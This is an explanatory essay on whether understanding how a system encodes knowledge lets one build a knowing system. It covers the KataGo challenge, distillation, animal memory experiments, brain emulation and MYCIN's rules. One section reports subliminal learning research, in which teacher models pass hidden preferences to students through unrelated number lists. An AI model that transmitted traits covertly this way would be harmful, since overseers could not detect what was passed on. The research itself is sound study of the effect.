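# Does understanding how a system stores knowledge tell us how to build a system that knows?

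## The claim and its terms

Knowledge representation is the study of how a system holds information in a form that it can use. The subject took shape in the first decades of artificial intelligence, when programmers typed facts into computers by hand. It has come back with neural networks, which acquire their knowledge by training and hold it as long lists of numbers. In both periods researchers have tried to read what a system has stored, with some success, and success of this kind invites a further step:

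- Premise: we can read the knowledge stored in a system well enough to copy it.
- Conclusion: we know how to construct a system that knows.

In this report, a knowing system is one that holds information about something and uses it to answer or act correctly in many situations. A go program that finds good moves in positions it has never seen is a knowing system, but a printed collection of go games is not, because nothing in the book uses the information. The definition leaves open whether a program has beliefs or experiences. An encoding is the physical or formal pattern in which a system stores an item of knowledge.

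### Why the inference is tempting

Someone who knows a code can usually both read and write it. A person who can read the notes from the holes in a player piano's paper roll can also punch a new tune into a blank one. Reading and writing look like one skill, and a person who can write for the machine seems to understand how it makes music.

DanielFilan (2021), in *Challenge*, takes the same step with AI, from fully understanding what a system knows to knowing how to build one. He asked readers of the AI Alignment Forum to learn literally everything that the best public go program knew about go. That program was then KataGo, which combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. He thought anyone who met the challenge should be able to say how the program would respond to an unfamiliar strategy without trying it out, and to write a new program that plays the same way "without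 copying over all the numbers". Among the drawbacks of success, he listed the chance that people would learn how to build a highly capable AI without deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, which programs like KataGo depend on.

ACrackedPot, a commenter in the *Challenge* thread, used the same link between knowing and building to argue that the whole request was confused. In ACrackedPot's view, people can move their arms, throw balls and walk, but they don't know how to do these things in the sense the challenge requires, because someone who did could build an arm without much trouble and attach it to a person who lacked one. As an analogy, ACrackedPot said that someone who knows how to add has enough information to build a simple mechanical calculator, "given some additional mechanical knowledge", but someone who only knows which keys to press does not.

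The argument treats building as the test of knowing, so it concludes that someone who cannot build an arm lacks the knowledge. This is the inference above in reverse, and it fails at the qualification about mechanical knowledge. Carrying the one is part of addition, and many schoolchildren can do it without being able to make the gears and ratchets of an adding machine. The arm is an even harder case for the argument. A complete list of which nerve signals produce which movements would let a surgeon control an existing arm, but it would not explain how to grow muscle.

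### Store, reader and acquisition process

Three letters help keep these bodies of knowledge apart. The store, E, is the part or aspect of a system that holds its knowledge. The reader, R, is the machinery (never a person) that turns what is in the store into answers or actions. The acquisition process, L, is whatever puts knowledge into the store, such as hand entry, calculation or training. In the player piano, E is the roll, R is the piano with its bellows and hammers, and L is the process that decides where the holes go and punches them.

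The point that a store does nothing without a reader is an old one in AI. In *The Knowledge Level*, the first presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Newell (1980) called a data structure "by itself" impotent and offered a slogan equation: representation = knowledge + access. Access is a computation that uses resources of its own. Newell concluded that a researcher who has the data structures, but not the procedures that generate knowledge from them, cannot use them in an engineered system. Natural language was one of his examples. Everyone can inspect the sentences, and every speaker embodies some of the procedures for understanding them, much as the person who can move an arm embodies procedures for moving it. But this didn't help AI as long as nobody could make those procedures explicit.

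Psychologists reached a similar view in a dispute over whether the mind stores mental images as something like pictures or as abstract propositions. *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (Anderson, 1978) argues that nobody can evaluate a claim for either representation without specifying the processes that operate on it.

The relation can be put exactly. Write R(e, q) for the answer that the reader gives to question q when the store is in state e. Let c be a content: a fact or body of facts that a system might hold, such as that the capital of Kenya is Nairobi. To understand the encoding is to know a map m from contents to store states such that, for every content c in the range of interest and every question q that c settles,

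R(m(c), q) = the answer to q that is right according to c.

Suppose a builder has a working reader R and knows m. The builder can pick any c and put the store into state m(c), and by the definition of m the system will answer in accordance with c. The builder can therefore fill a store for a reader that already exists, as the piano-roll case illustrates.

Building a system from nothing requires more than m. The condition that defines m includes R, so m relates a store to a particular reader. It specifies what that reader must output, but not how to build one. For example, the eight bits 01000001 represent the letter A in a program that reads text and the number 65 in a program that reads integers. A person can know both conventions without having either program.

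A defender of the inference could fairly reply that someone who knows m can build a reader from it. The reader would take a store state e, find the content c for which m(c) = e, and answer q according to c. This works for simple facts. If c is "the capital of Kenya is Nairobi" and q asks for the capital of Kenya, c states the answer. For other contents, nearly all of the work is in deriving the answer from c. The rules of go determine who wins from every position with best play, but someone who can write those rules in any notation still does not have a system that can play go.

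The contents also have to come from somewhere, since m takes c as an input. The commenter interstice stated this difficulty most clearly in the *Challenge* discussion. Much of a go bot's knowledge might be a weighted sum of 20,000 board features that happens to predict winning (the figure is an illustration, not a measurement of KataGo). The coefficients may not compress into anything shorter; they may simply be the numbers that predict best. A person could understand what such a sum is, and even what every feature in it means, and still have no way to work out the coefficients by thought. interstice made a similar point about chess endgame tables, and granted that the challenge becomes more feasible if "a giant linear combination of features" counts as understanding. For the premise, it probably should count, because the encoding is clear even though the builder still lacks the content.

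Donald Hobson, commenting on DanielFilan's post, gave a stronger version. A second team could train a similar program with a different random seed and slightly different settings, and it would play about as well but choose a different move in many positions. Nobody can rederive the original program's numbers from first principles, because nobody derived them that way to begin with. One can only copy them or pick new ones. This is an argument against recreating one particular bot, but it matters much less for building a system that knows, because any equally good set of numbers would work. DanielFilan replied that he would be happy with an inexact description that captured the relevant details.

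An acquisition process can supply the numbers without containing the knowledge it produces. Richard Ngo, in the same exchange, held that a trained go network knows a great deal about go, in roughly the way a dog knows about running, while the algorithm behind it "can know arbitrarily few things". The laws of physics gave rise to people and know nothing. DanielFilan disagreed in part, arguing that a training program that simulates games and determines winners must at least contain the rules and the winning condition. Even on his view, the rules are a tiny fraction of what a strong player knows.

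So a builder can make a new knowing system in two ways. One is to combine R with L, without ever learning m. The other is to combine R with m and a stock of contents taken from people, books or another system. The conclusion of the inference could therefore be true for reasons unrelated to its premise, as it is for any engineer who trains a network without looking inside. The claim to test is that being able to read the store enables a builder to make a system that knows.

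### Three kinds of copying

The premise speaks of copying, and the word covers operations that demand very different amounts of understanding.

A whole copy is a duplicate of the entire system. A person can make one by copying the file that holds a network's numbers, without understanding the encoding. Participants in the go discussion saw that this had to be ruled out. In the *Challenge* thread, DirectedEvolution proposed that knowing the bot means predicting its moves, and immediately added a list of strategies to prohibit. The first were running a second instance of the bot on the same position and tracing the source code by hand.

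Copy by imitation means training a second system to reproduce the outputs of the first. It requires the first system's answers and a way for the second to learn, but it doesn't require knowing how the first system encodes its knowledge. It also can't reveal that encoding, because two systems can agree on every answer and store what they know in quite different ways. Anderson showed that wide classes of different representations, each paired with suitable processes, yield identical predictions about behaviour. He concluded that without decisive physiological data, nobody could tell from outside whether an internal representation is pictorial or propositional.

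An item copy reads one piece of knowledge out of one system and writes it into another, which requires knowing how each system encodes it. Suppose the first system has store state e₁ and map m₁, and the second has map m₂. The copier finds the content c for which m₁(c) = e₁, then writes m₂(c) into the second store. Only one c corresponds to e₁ if any two different contents imply different answers to at least one question. If two such contents had the same store state, R would have to give two different answers to the same question from the same state, which a deterministic reader cannot do. Even when c is unique, computing it from e₁ may not be feasible.

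Real stores hold many items at once, so the copier has to change the store so that questions about the new item get the new answer while the answers to all other questions stay the same. This is easy in a filing cabinet but may be very hard in a store where items overlap. A method that inserts one fact but damages others that overlap with it shows only a partial understanding of the encoding.

The premise is about item copy. If it were about whole copies or imitation, it would be true even of systems that nobody understands, and it would not support the conclusion. The premise does not require one person to hold everything in their head. Nisan, a commenter on DanielFilan's post, suggested knowing "in a lazy sense", through a tool that correctly explains any game, move or principle on request. Having such a tool can count as possessing m, provided that the tool reads the store and does not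 simply run the original system and report its output.

### Symbolic systems and neural networks

A symbolic system is a program that holds knowledge as explicit statements and applies stated rules to them. Its store might contain "Anna is a parent of Ben", "Ben is a parent of Carla" and "a parent of a parent is a grandparent". Its reader, the inference engine, matches these statements against each other and derives that Anna is a grandparent of Carla, which nobody typed in. The statement about grandparents is part of the store, while the general rule for inferring "B" from "if A then B" and "A" is part of the reader. Newell saw a particular virtue in logic because people have made both its data structure and its rules of inference explicit and understand both well.

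A neural network is a large function made of simple units in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed function f, such as one that turns negative values into zero. Its output is f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b). The weights are set during training and determine how the network behaves. In ordinary use, they stay the same from one input to the next. The units' outputs are called activations, and they change with every input. Lasting knowledge is therefore stored in the weights, while the activations hold temporary results for the current input.

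Training usually uses gradient descent. The weights start at random values. The network produces an output for an example, and a formula called the loss measures how wrong that output is. For each weight, the program calculates the rate at which the loss would change if that weight alone rose slightly. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, w ← w − η · ∂loss/∂w, where η sets the size of the step, and repeats the process over very many examples. People choose the data, the loss and the arrangement of the layers, but not the individual weights, so they have to investigate afterwards what the weights encode.

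Most current language models are networks called transformers. They split text into short pieces called tokens and pass a vector, or list of numbers, for each token position through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer that moves information between positions. The layer computes a query, a key and a value from each position's vector. It then compares each position's query with the keys of the positions available to it, converts the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the corresponding values. In "The capital of Kenya is", attention can bring information about Kenya to the last position, where the model predicts the next word.

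The other main part of a block is the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which processes each token position separately and holds much of the model's factual knowledge. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix of weights to get a longer list of numbers, applies the function f, multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length, and adds the result to the vector. In the simplest case, one row of the first matrix might respond to Kenya, and the matching column of the second might push the output towards Nairobi. In trained networks, many items usually share the same weights, which is called superposed storage.

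The letters E and R fit symbolic systems better than they fit networks. In a symbolic system, a programmer can point to the file of statements and to the separate program that uses them. In a network, the weights are the store, but they also do much of the reading, and the code that multiplies and adds supplies only the reader's basic structure. For example, the same training run produces both the weights that carry "Kenya" to the last position and the weights that link Kenya to Nairobi.

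### Dretske's thesis

The philosopher Fred Dretske defended a principle that looks like the inference from understanding to building. *If You Can't Make One, You Don't Know How It Works* (Dretske 1994) takes its title as its thesis and applies it to minds. Dretske believed the title was true "in the relevant sense of all the relevant words", but he admitted at the start that he did not know how to specify that sense.

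A person can understand how something works but be unable to build it because the materials are missing or too expensive, or the law forbids it. A person can also build something without understanding it. Dretske's son once assembled a television from a kit by following the manual, and learned nothing about how television works. Dretske therefore claimed only that the ability to build something is necessary for understanding it, not that it is sufficient, and he cared little whether anyone could physically build it. His improved wording, included in the Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi course page *Robot Intentionality III*, is that if you do not know how to make something, or how it is made, you do not really understand how it works.

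This implies that whoever understands how a thing works knows how to make one, or at least how one is made. Like the inference about stored knowledge, the thesis goes from understanding to making, so a defender of the inference could accept it and argue in two steps: whoever grasps a system's encoding knows how the system works, and whoever knows how it works knows how to make one. Dretske supplies the second step but gives no support for the first, which is the disputed one.

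His own standard for a recipe counts against it. The passage on the Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi page requires a recipe for thought to start from parts that one already understands and that lack the capacity the recipe is meant to create. A recipe for cake cannot list a small cake as an ingredient. The recipe that knowledge of m provides is to obtain a working reader and then write m(c) into its store. But that reader can already turn stored patterns into right answers, which is a large part of what the builder wanted to create.

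However, an investigator who learns m may also learn a good deal about R, because finding out what a pattern encodes requires watching what R does with it. How much they learn about R is an empirical question, and there is no reason to expect the same answer for an inference engine that somebody wrote as for a network that acquired its reading machinery through training.

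## Copying knowledge with little understanding of it

Engineers routinely copy trained neural networks, and neuroscientists have made mice afraid of a place where nothing bad had happened to them. Either result could be taken as evidence that someone understands how the system stores knowledge. The strength of that evidence depends on what they had to know about the encoding and how much the existing system did by itself.

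### Duplicating a weight file

A trained network is stored as a file of weights, which anyone can copy like any other file. If the second computer has code for the same arrangement of layers, the copy will give the same answers as the original, apart from small rounding differences. The file contains most of R along with E, so the person copying it doesn't have to understand or rebuild either one. Engineers can also average the weights of closely related models, and often get a working model, without interpreting the weights.

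A network can compute the same function with different weights. If an engineer swaps two units in a hidden layer and moves each unit's incoming and outgoing weights with it, many numbers in the file change but the function doesn't, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) thought that people tend to identify a model's knowledge with its parameter values, which makes it hard to see how the model's form could change while its knowledge stays the same. They preferred to think of the knowledge as a learned mapping from inputs to outputs. This view leaves out the encoding, which suits their purpose of moving knowledge between networks of different sizes.

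### Distillation

Their method, distillation, trains one network, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. These probabilities contain much more information than the teacher's best guess alone. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a good image classifier, which will rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck but is still many times more likely to do that than to mistake it for a carrot. The relative probabilities of such mistakes show how the teacher generalises.

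For each class i, the teacher computes a score zᵢ, or logit. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together, so that the small ones become large enough to influence training. Here is the BMW picture with made-up logits for a teacher and a half-trained student:

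| | BMW | Garbage truck | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's logits | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Teacher's probabilities, T = 1 | 99.75% | 0.25% | 0.0006% |
| Teacher's probabilities, T = 6 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| Student's logits | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Student's probabilities, T = 6 | 57.6% | 21.2% | 21.2% |

The student already gets the right answer, but it gives the truck and the carrot the same probability. If the only training signal were the correct label, "BMW", gradient descent would push both wrong logits down by the same amount. When the student is trained on the teacher's probabilities at T = 6, the gradient of the loss with respect to each of its logits is (qᵢ − pᵢ)/T, where p is the teacher's probability and q the student's. This is negative for the BMW and the truck and positive for the carrot, so a training step raises the truck's logit and lowers the carrot's.

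When the correct labels are available, the loss usually has two parts:

loss = a · T² · H(p, q at temperature T) + (1 − a) · H(correct label, q at temperature 1)

H(p, q) is the cross-entropy, −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ, which is smallest when q equals p. The weight a sets the balance between the parts. The gradients from the teacher's softened probabilities shrink in proportion to 1/T², so the factor T² keeps the balance steady when the temperature changes. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with a much lower weight on the correct labels. After training, the student runs at a temperature of 1.

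They tried this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images. A large network made 67 test errors, and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities at a temperature of 20, it made 74. In another run, they removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. It still got 877 of the 1,010 test 3s right, because it had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the large network gave to other digits. Raising a single number, the bias for the class "3", brought its accuracy on the test 3s to 98.6%. That figure is a little high, because they chose the size of the correction by looking at test performance.

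In language models the classes are the possible next tokens, so the teacher supplies a new set of probabilities at every position in a text. In one current form, on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies target probabilities at each position, so the teacher corrects the student in situations that the student's own choices lead to. The teacher can be the same network with extra information in its prompt. *TISD* (2026) describes a version that also inserts a token the teacher favours, lets the student continue from there, and collects the teacher's targets for what follows. *Compatibility Matters* (2026) is about choosing between several teachers at each token.

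Like all copying by imitation, these methods don't examine how the teacher encodes its knowledge. They also provide no way to select a single fact and transfer only that fact.

### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, reported that distillation can pass on more than what is in the teacher's answers. They instructed a teacher model to love owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and trained a student on those numbers. The student came to favour owls too.

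*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example of the procedure. The experimenters give the teacher a hidden instruction, "You love owls." They then show it the numbers 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711 and ask for up to ten more, and it answers 654, 823, 571 and so on. They discard any answer that isn't just numbers in the requested format. The student, a copy of the same base model without the instruction, trains on the remaining answers. The experimenters then ask the student many versions of a question such as "Name your favorite animal using only one word."

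The size of the effect varies greatly with the training method. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher instructed to love cats. When they let every weight change, the student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time. When they used the most restricted form of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), it did so 87% of the time. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. The rank is the number of independent directions the correction can use.

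A few months earlier, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) had concluded in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect was a fragile by-product of LoRA. They found that it was strongest at middling ranks and vanished when all the weights could change. It also depended on context: a preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when the student saw the same standard system prompt in training and testing, but only to 12.9% when the test left that prompt out. Feng and colleagues dispute the claim about LoRA. Once they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, transfer fell steadily as the rank rose, and ordinary penalties on large weight changes also strengthened it. They also found that full fine-tuning needs orders of magnitude more data than LoRA at rank 2. This is fairly good evidence that LoRA isn't essential. However, they report each set-up at the learning rate that gave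 the strongest preference, so 87% is closer to a best case than to a typical result. The dependence on context may well be real.

One sentence of instruction can also produce a fondness for cats. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), a team that includes three of the original researchers, tested whether a student could acquire something harder to prompt for. They created an arbitrary function that turns four integers into four others by filling a 420-parameter neural network with random numbers. The teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn the function, after which its predictions explained 92% of the variation in the outputs. The team had this teacher write 250,000 continuations of word lists and 10,000 answers to everyday instructions, then removed all digits and task-related words. After a student learned to match the teacher's probabilities on this text, its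 predictions explained 38% of the variation. The best straight-line formula explains 27%, so the student had learned some of the function's curvature, but far from all of it.

The result needed the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each position. A student trained only on the words learned to answer with four integers, but its answers explained none of the variation. Plain text did transfer a skill that the student already had in a weak form. The student's accuracy at counting letters in a phrase rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after it trained on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated questions.

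The starting model matters a great deal. When Dubiński and colleagues gave the letter-counting teacher's answers to a student from another model family, the student's accuracy was 9.5%, against 9.3% for a control. The student could learn the task, since direct training raised its accuracy to 80.9%. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, also found much weaker transfer between different models than between copies of one model, and Feng and colleagues found only a little transfer between different models. Same-model transfer may not stay stronger throughout training, since *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) lists cases in which the order reverses. A shared starting model therefore helps greatly but is probably not a strict requirement.

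Cloud and colleagues offered a theorem to explain why the shared starting weights matter. Chauhan and Shah (2026) state it in words in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*: if the two models start from the same weights, one sufficiently small gradient step on any output of the teacher moves the student's weights towards the teacher's on average, whatever the training inputs. The core of the argument is short if the student minimises the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's.

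1. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights. A small training step on the trait moves the teacher to θ₀ + εd, where d is the direction that lowers the trait's loss fastest and ε is a small number.
2. Take any input x, however unrelated. Let J be the table of rates at which the outputs for x change when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs for x now differ from the student's by about εJd.
3. A gradient step that shrinks this difference moves the student's weights in the direction εJᵀJd.
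4. The dot product of that direction with d is ε‖Jd‖², which can't be negative. To a first approximation, then, the student's step also lowers the trait's loss, or at worst leaves it unchanged.

These steps don't require x to be related to the trait. But the student has to start at θ₀, because otherwise the difference in outputs in step 2 also reflects the different starting points.

The proof covers a single training step, but real training takes thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested the longer case on MNIST, using networks with ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones. The teacher learned to classify digits with the ten. The student started from the same weights and learned to match the teacher's three spare outputs on random noise alone. It then classified 55.3% of real digits correctly, averaged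 over 100 runs, where chance is about 10%. The direction that improved the match was almost at right angles to the direction that improved digit recognition, but on 78% of the steps the two were slightly aligned. Removing the shared part from each step reduced accuracy to 10.1%, while the student matched the spare outputs as well as before. In this small network, at least, this slight alignment adds up over many steps and causes the transfer.

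Chauhan and Shah used a similar set-up to show that the information in the outputs is not enough for the student to learn the digits. With a higher learning rate, the teacher still recognised 94.8% of the digits, and its spare outputs contained nearly as much information about them. But its weights had moved far from the starting weights it shared with the student, and the student's accuracy was 10.4%.

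Researchers have since identified part of the signal. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured the average shift in a model's activations caused by an instruction such as "You love cats". Adding this shift, a vector, to the activations of an uninstructed model produces much of the same preference. Students trained on the numbers developed a shift in nearly the same direction, and cancelling it removed more than half of the preference. This helps explain why transfer between models failed, since one model's vector was a poor guide to the numbers another model wrote. But it doesn't explain everything. For the random function, Dubiński and colleagues trained a vector directly on the task, and it scored 39%, as good as the student. On inputs between whole numbers, the vector scored only 11%, while the student scored 29%.

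People can roughly describe what passes between the models when the trait is a simple preference, but nobody has shown how a list of ordinary words conveys an arbitrary function of four numbers, even though that transfer worked. Two copies of one model have almost the same encoding, and gradient descent makes the changes, so the experimenter never has to work out m(c) for the content c being transferred.

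### Memories written into animals

Nobody can copy a mouse's brain like a file or train it by gradient descent, so an experimenter who wants to implant a memory in it has to know at least where and when to intervene.

The best-known case is a false fear memory that Ramirez and colleagues created in mice in 2013. They used optogenetics, in which an added gene makes neurons produce a light-sensitive protein, so that light from an optical fibre makes them fire. They selected the neurons using *c-fos*, a gene that switches on in recently active cells. *Neurophotonics Approaches for the Study of Pattern Separation* summarises the design. A mouse explored a harmless chamber, A, and the cells active in its dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, became light-sensitive. In a different chamber, B, the researchers shone light on those cells while the mouse received shocks. According to *Identification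 and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus*, the mouse later froze in A, where it had never been shocked, but not in a third chamber.

The team knew which region to target and when to switch on the light, but it didn't have to know what any single cell contributes to the memory of chamber A, because *c-fos* picked out the cells. The region and timing mattered. *Identification and optogenetic manipulation* contrasts this result with an earlier attempt that used a drug to activate labelled cells across the forebrain and midbrain for minutes to hours. Those mice didn't show increased fear in either chamber alone. They recalled the memory only when they were in the second chamber and on the drug.

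The lit cells also may not be where the fear is stored. *The search for a hippocampal engram* raises this doubt about stimulating the dentate gyrus after ordinary fear training. The light may only make the animal perceive the chamber, and another part of the brain may store the link to the shock. Stimulating the retina in exactly the right pattern would probably also make the animal freeze, but that wouldn't show that the retina stores the fear.

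Experimenters can use the part of the brain's code for smells that they have worked out. Neurons with the odour receptor M71 respond to acetophenone, and their fibres converge on particular spots in the olfactory bulb. In *Fat sensory cues in early life program central response to food*, researchers shone light on those spots in adult mice while giving them food. The mice then preferred the side of a box that smelled of acetophenone, though they had been trained with light instead of the smell. Mice without the light-sensitive protein showed no preference. Vetere and colleagues had earlier found that the olfactory bulb can support similar artificial memories. In the food experiment, the team knew which fibres signal acetophenone, but the food was real, and the mouse's own brain formed the association between the smell and the food.

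In songbirds, light can help the brain learn new material that the bird hears. *Disinhibition enables vocal repertoire expansion after a critical period* describes adult zebra finches, which normally keep the song they learned when young. For four weeks, the researchers played the birds an artificial song 200 times a day. During each playback, they used light to silence inhibitory cells in HVC, a region that controls song. The birds began to produce new song elements. Because the birds got the information by hearing it, the researchers had to know which cells normally stop the circuit from learning it, but not how HVC represents a syllable. A computer model in *An avian cortical circuit for chunking tutor song syllables* suggests how HVC might store what the bird hears. In the model, activity in NIf, a region that feeds into HVC, trained HVC to form a separate sequence of firing for each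 syllable.

Deadwyler, Berger and colleagues (2013), in *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus*, came closest to sending a memory from one brain to another. Their rats pressed one of two levers, waited, and then had to choose the other lever when both appeared. Electrodes recorded from two connected areas of the hippocampus, CA3 and CA1, at eight matched pairs of sites on each side of the brain. The researchers fitted a mathematical model that predicts firing in CA1 from firing in CA3, and used it to identify the CA1 patterns that occurred when a rat made its first press on trials it later got right.

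They then tested two rats at once in separate chambers. The donor had long practice with delays, while the recipient knew the rules but had never waited more than about three seconds. When the donor's brain produced a strong pattern, the equipment delivered it as electrical pulses to the recipient's CA1, and the recipient then faced a delay of 8, 12 or 16 seconds. The five recipients chose correctly significantly more often with the pulses than without them, though they did worse than fully trained rats. Scrambled patterns and pulses delivered three seconds late didn't help.

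These controls make it likely that the pattern mattered, but they don't quite show that the pulses told the recipient which lever it had pressed. Both rats had just pressed a lever in the same position, so the recipient already had that information and may only have needed help remembering it. Testing this would require sending the "left" pattern to a rat that had pressed the right-hand lever, and the controls Deadwyler and colleagues describe don't include this. A later paper, *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients*, suggests a further possible explanation. The method may help partly because it never stimulates faster than 20 pulses a second, whereas fast stimulation of the hippocampus can impair memory.

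The rat team needed to know more about the encoding than the mouse teams did, but it had only a statistical relation between 16 recording sites on each side of the brain, fitted for one task. In every experiment, the animal's own brain supplied the reader and most of the acquisition process. It recognised the chamber, linked it to the shock, kept the link for later and turned it into freezing. None of the teams could have built a system that does this. Even the general knowledge of how the dentate gyrus handles memories is narrow. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* points out that the main principles come almost entirely from studies of fear.

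### Whole brain emulation and wiring diagrams

Whole brain emulation is a proposal to copy an entire brain by preserving it, scanning its structure in very fine detail, and simulating its neurons and their connections on a computer. It is attractive because it seems to need no theory of cognition. If the simulated parts affect one another as the real parts do, the simulation should remember and reason as the original did, even if nobody knows which synapses hold the memory of a face.

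Emulating a brain resembles copying a weight file, but it requires more knowledge. A weight file comes with exact code for multiplying and adding, and nobody has such code for a brain. People building an emulation would have to know how each type of neuron responds to its inputs, how synapses change with experience, and which physical details they can safely leave out. This theory of the components could be complete without explaining how they represent a face or a route home. The builders of a successful emulation would therefore have made a system that knows, though they might not be able to read anything stored in it.

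Reading a memory from a static wiring diagram, or connectome, would be much better evidence of understanding. A connectome records which neurons connect to which, and sometimes how large the connections are. The test would be to take the connectome of an animal with an unknown history and say what the animal had learned. No one appears to have read a specific learned memory this way yet. The mouse and rat experiments don't count, because they relied on activity in a living animal to find the right cells or patterns. The smell experiment shows that reading a connectome also requires a way to tell what its cells signal. Researchers can tell what the M71 fibres signal because they can trace them back to a receptor whose preferred odour they know. A cell deep in the hippocampus has no such direct link to a known receptor. What it signals depends on long chains of connections, whose strengths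 and dynamics a static diagram gives only in part.

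## Symbolic systems keep their facts apart from the engine that uses them

The programmers of a symbolic system decide what its symbols mean before they store any facts in it, whereas a wiring diagram of a brain doesn't show what the cells signal. If reading a system's knowledge ever leads to building a system that knows, it should do so with symbolic systems.

Brian Cantwell Smith described what such programs have in common in his 1982 doctoral thesis at MIT. Rapaport (2004), in *The Knowledge-Representation Hypothesis*, reproduces two versions of Smith's claim. According to one of them, any intelligent mechanical process contains structures that meet two conditions:

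- Outside observers naturally read them as statements of what the process knows.
- Whether or not anyone reads them that way, they play a "formal but causal and essential role" in producing the behaviour that shows this knowledge.

"Formal" means that the machinery responds to a structure's shape, not its meaning. If a program uses the word ROD for rod-shaped bacteria and a programmer replaces it with XQ7 everywhere, including in the list of answers that users may type, the program will work as before, though outsiders will find it harder to read. The requirement of a causal role excludes mere labels, such as a comment in the code that correctly describes *E. coli*. The comment is easy to read, but deleting it doesn't change what the program does.

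Smith's other version adds that an internal process "computes with" the structures. The hypothesis therefore includes both a store and a reader, but it doesn't describe the reader. It is also a claim about every intelligent process, which no single program could establish. A program designed to fit the hypothesis can only show what follows where the hypothesis is true.

### A rule in MYCIN

MYCIN, which a team at Stanford developed in the 1970s, advised doctors on treating infections. Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* includes parts of a consultation about a 55-year-old man with a fever. His blood contained a rod-shaped bacterium that the laboratory hadn't yet identified. After asking a long series of questions, MYCIN listed four likely identities and recommended gentamicin, which covers all four, at a dose based on his weight.

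The program had about 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. Shortliffe, in *Details of the Consultation System*, gives this one, which MYCIN stores in the programming language LISP:

| Stored form | Meaning |
|---|---|
| (SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG) | If the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), |
| (SAME CNTXT MORPH ROD) | and it has the shape of a rod, |
| (SAME CNTXT AIR AEROBIC) | and it grows in air, |
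| (CONCLUDE CNTXT CLASS ENTEROBACTERIACEAE TALLY .8) | then there is evidence of strength .8 that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*. |

CNTXT stands for whichever organism the program is evaluating. MYCIN stores facts about the patient in a similar form, as an object, an attribute and a value. One such fact is that the shape of ORGANISM-1 is a rod. Each fact has a certainty factor between −1 and 1. A factor of 1 means the fact is definitely true, −1 means it is definitely false, and 0 means there is no evidence or the evidence balances. The .8 in the rule comes from a medical expert, who judged how strongly the three conditions together support the conclusion. TALLY is the certainty of the conditions themselves, and the program calculates it for each patient.

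The rule meets both of Smith's conditions. Anyone who knows a little bacteriology can read it, and changing ROD to COCCUS would change which patients it applies to.

### How the engine uses the rule

MYCIN's inference engine works by backward chaining. It starts from a question that it has to settle and looks for rules whose conclusions bear on it. If the conditions of those rules raise further questions, it handles them in the same way. To find the value of an attribute, such as an organism's class, the engine does the following:

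1. If the attribute is something a laboratory would normally report, ask the doctor. If the doctor knows the answer, stop.
2. Otherwise, fetch the list of all rules that conclude something about the attribute, and try each one.
3. To try a rule, go through its conditions in order. If a condition depends on an attribute that the engine hasn't yet investigated, go back to step 1 for that attribute. If a condition fails, drop the rule.
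4. If all the conditions hold, record the conclusion with its certainty factor.
5. If the rules give no answer and the doctor hasn't been asked yet, ask the doctor.

Every consultation starts with RULE092, which recommends treatment if some organism requires it. In one of van Melle's examples, this leads to a question about penicillinase, an enzyme that breaks down penicillin. RULE090 concludes that an organism requires treatment if, among other things, it is causing significant disease. Under RULE032, disease is significant if the organism came from a normally sterile source and isn't a contaminant. Under RULE039, a gram-positive organism in a blood culture may be a contaminant if someone added penicillinase to the culture, so MYCIN asks the doctor whether anyone did. The doctor can type WHY to see the rule that the program is trying to apply. Typing WHY again shows the rule that needs that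 rule's conclusion, and so on up the chain.

The engine's arithmetic is also short. In Shortliffe's example, the engine applies the rule about Enterobacteriaceae to an organism that is gram-negative with certainty 1.0, a rod with certainty .8 and aerobic with certainty .6. It takes the lowest of these, .6, and multiplies it by .8, the certainty the expert gave the rule, to get a certainty of .48 for the conclusion.

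Now suppose that another rule supports the same conclusion with a certainty of .5 (a made-up figure). For two positive values a and b, MYCIN calculates

a + b(1 − a) = .48 + .5 × .52 = .74

The new evidence halves the remaining distance to certainty. If two rules with certainties a and b combine to give r, then 1 − r = (1 − a)(1 − b). The order of the rules therefore makes no difference, and no number of uncertain rules can bring the total to 1.

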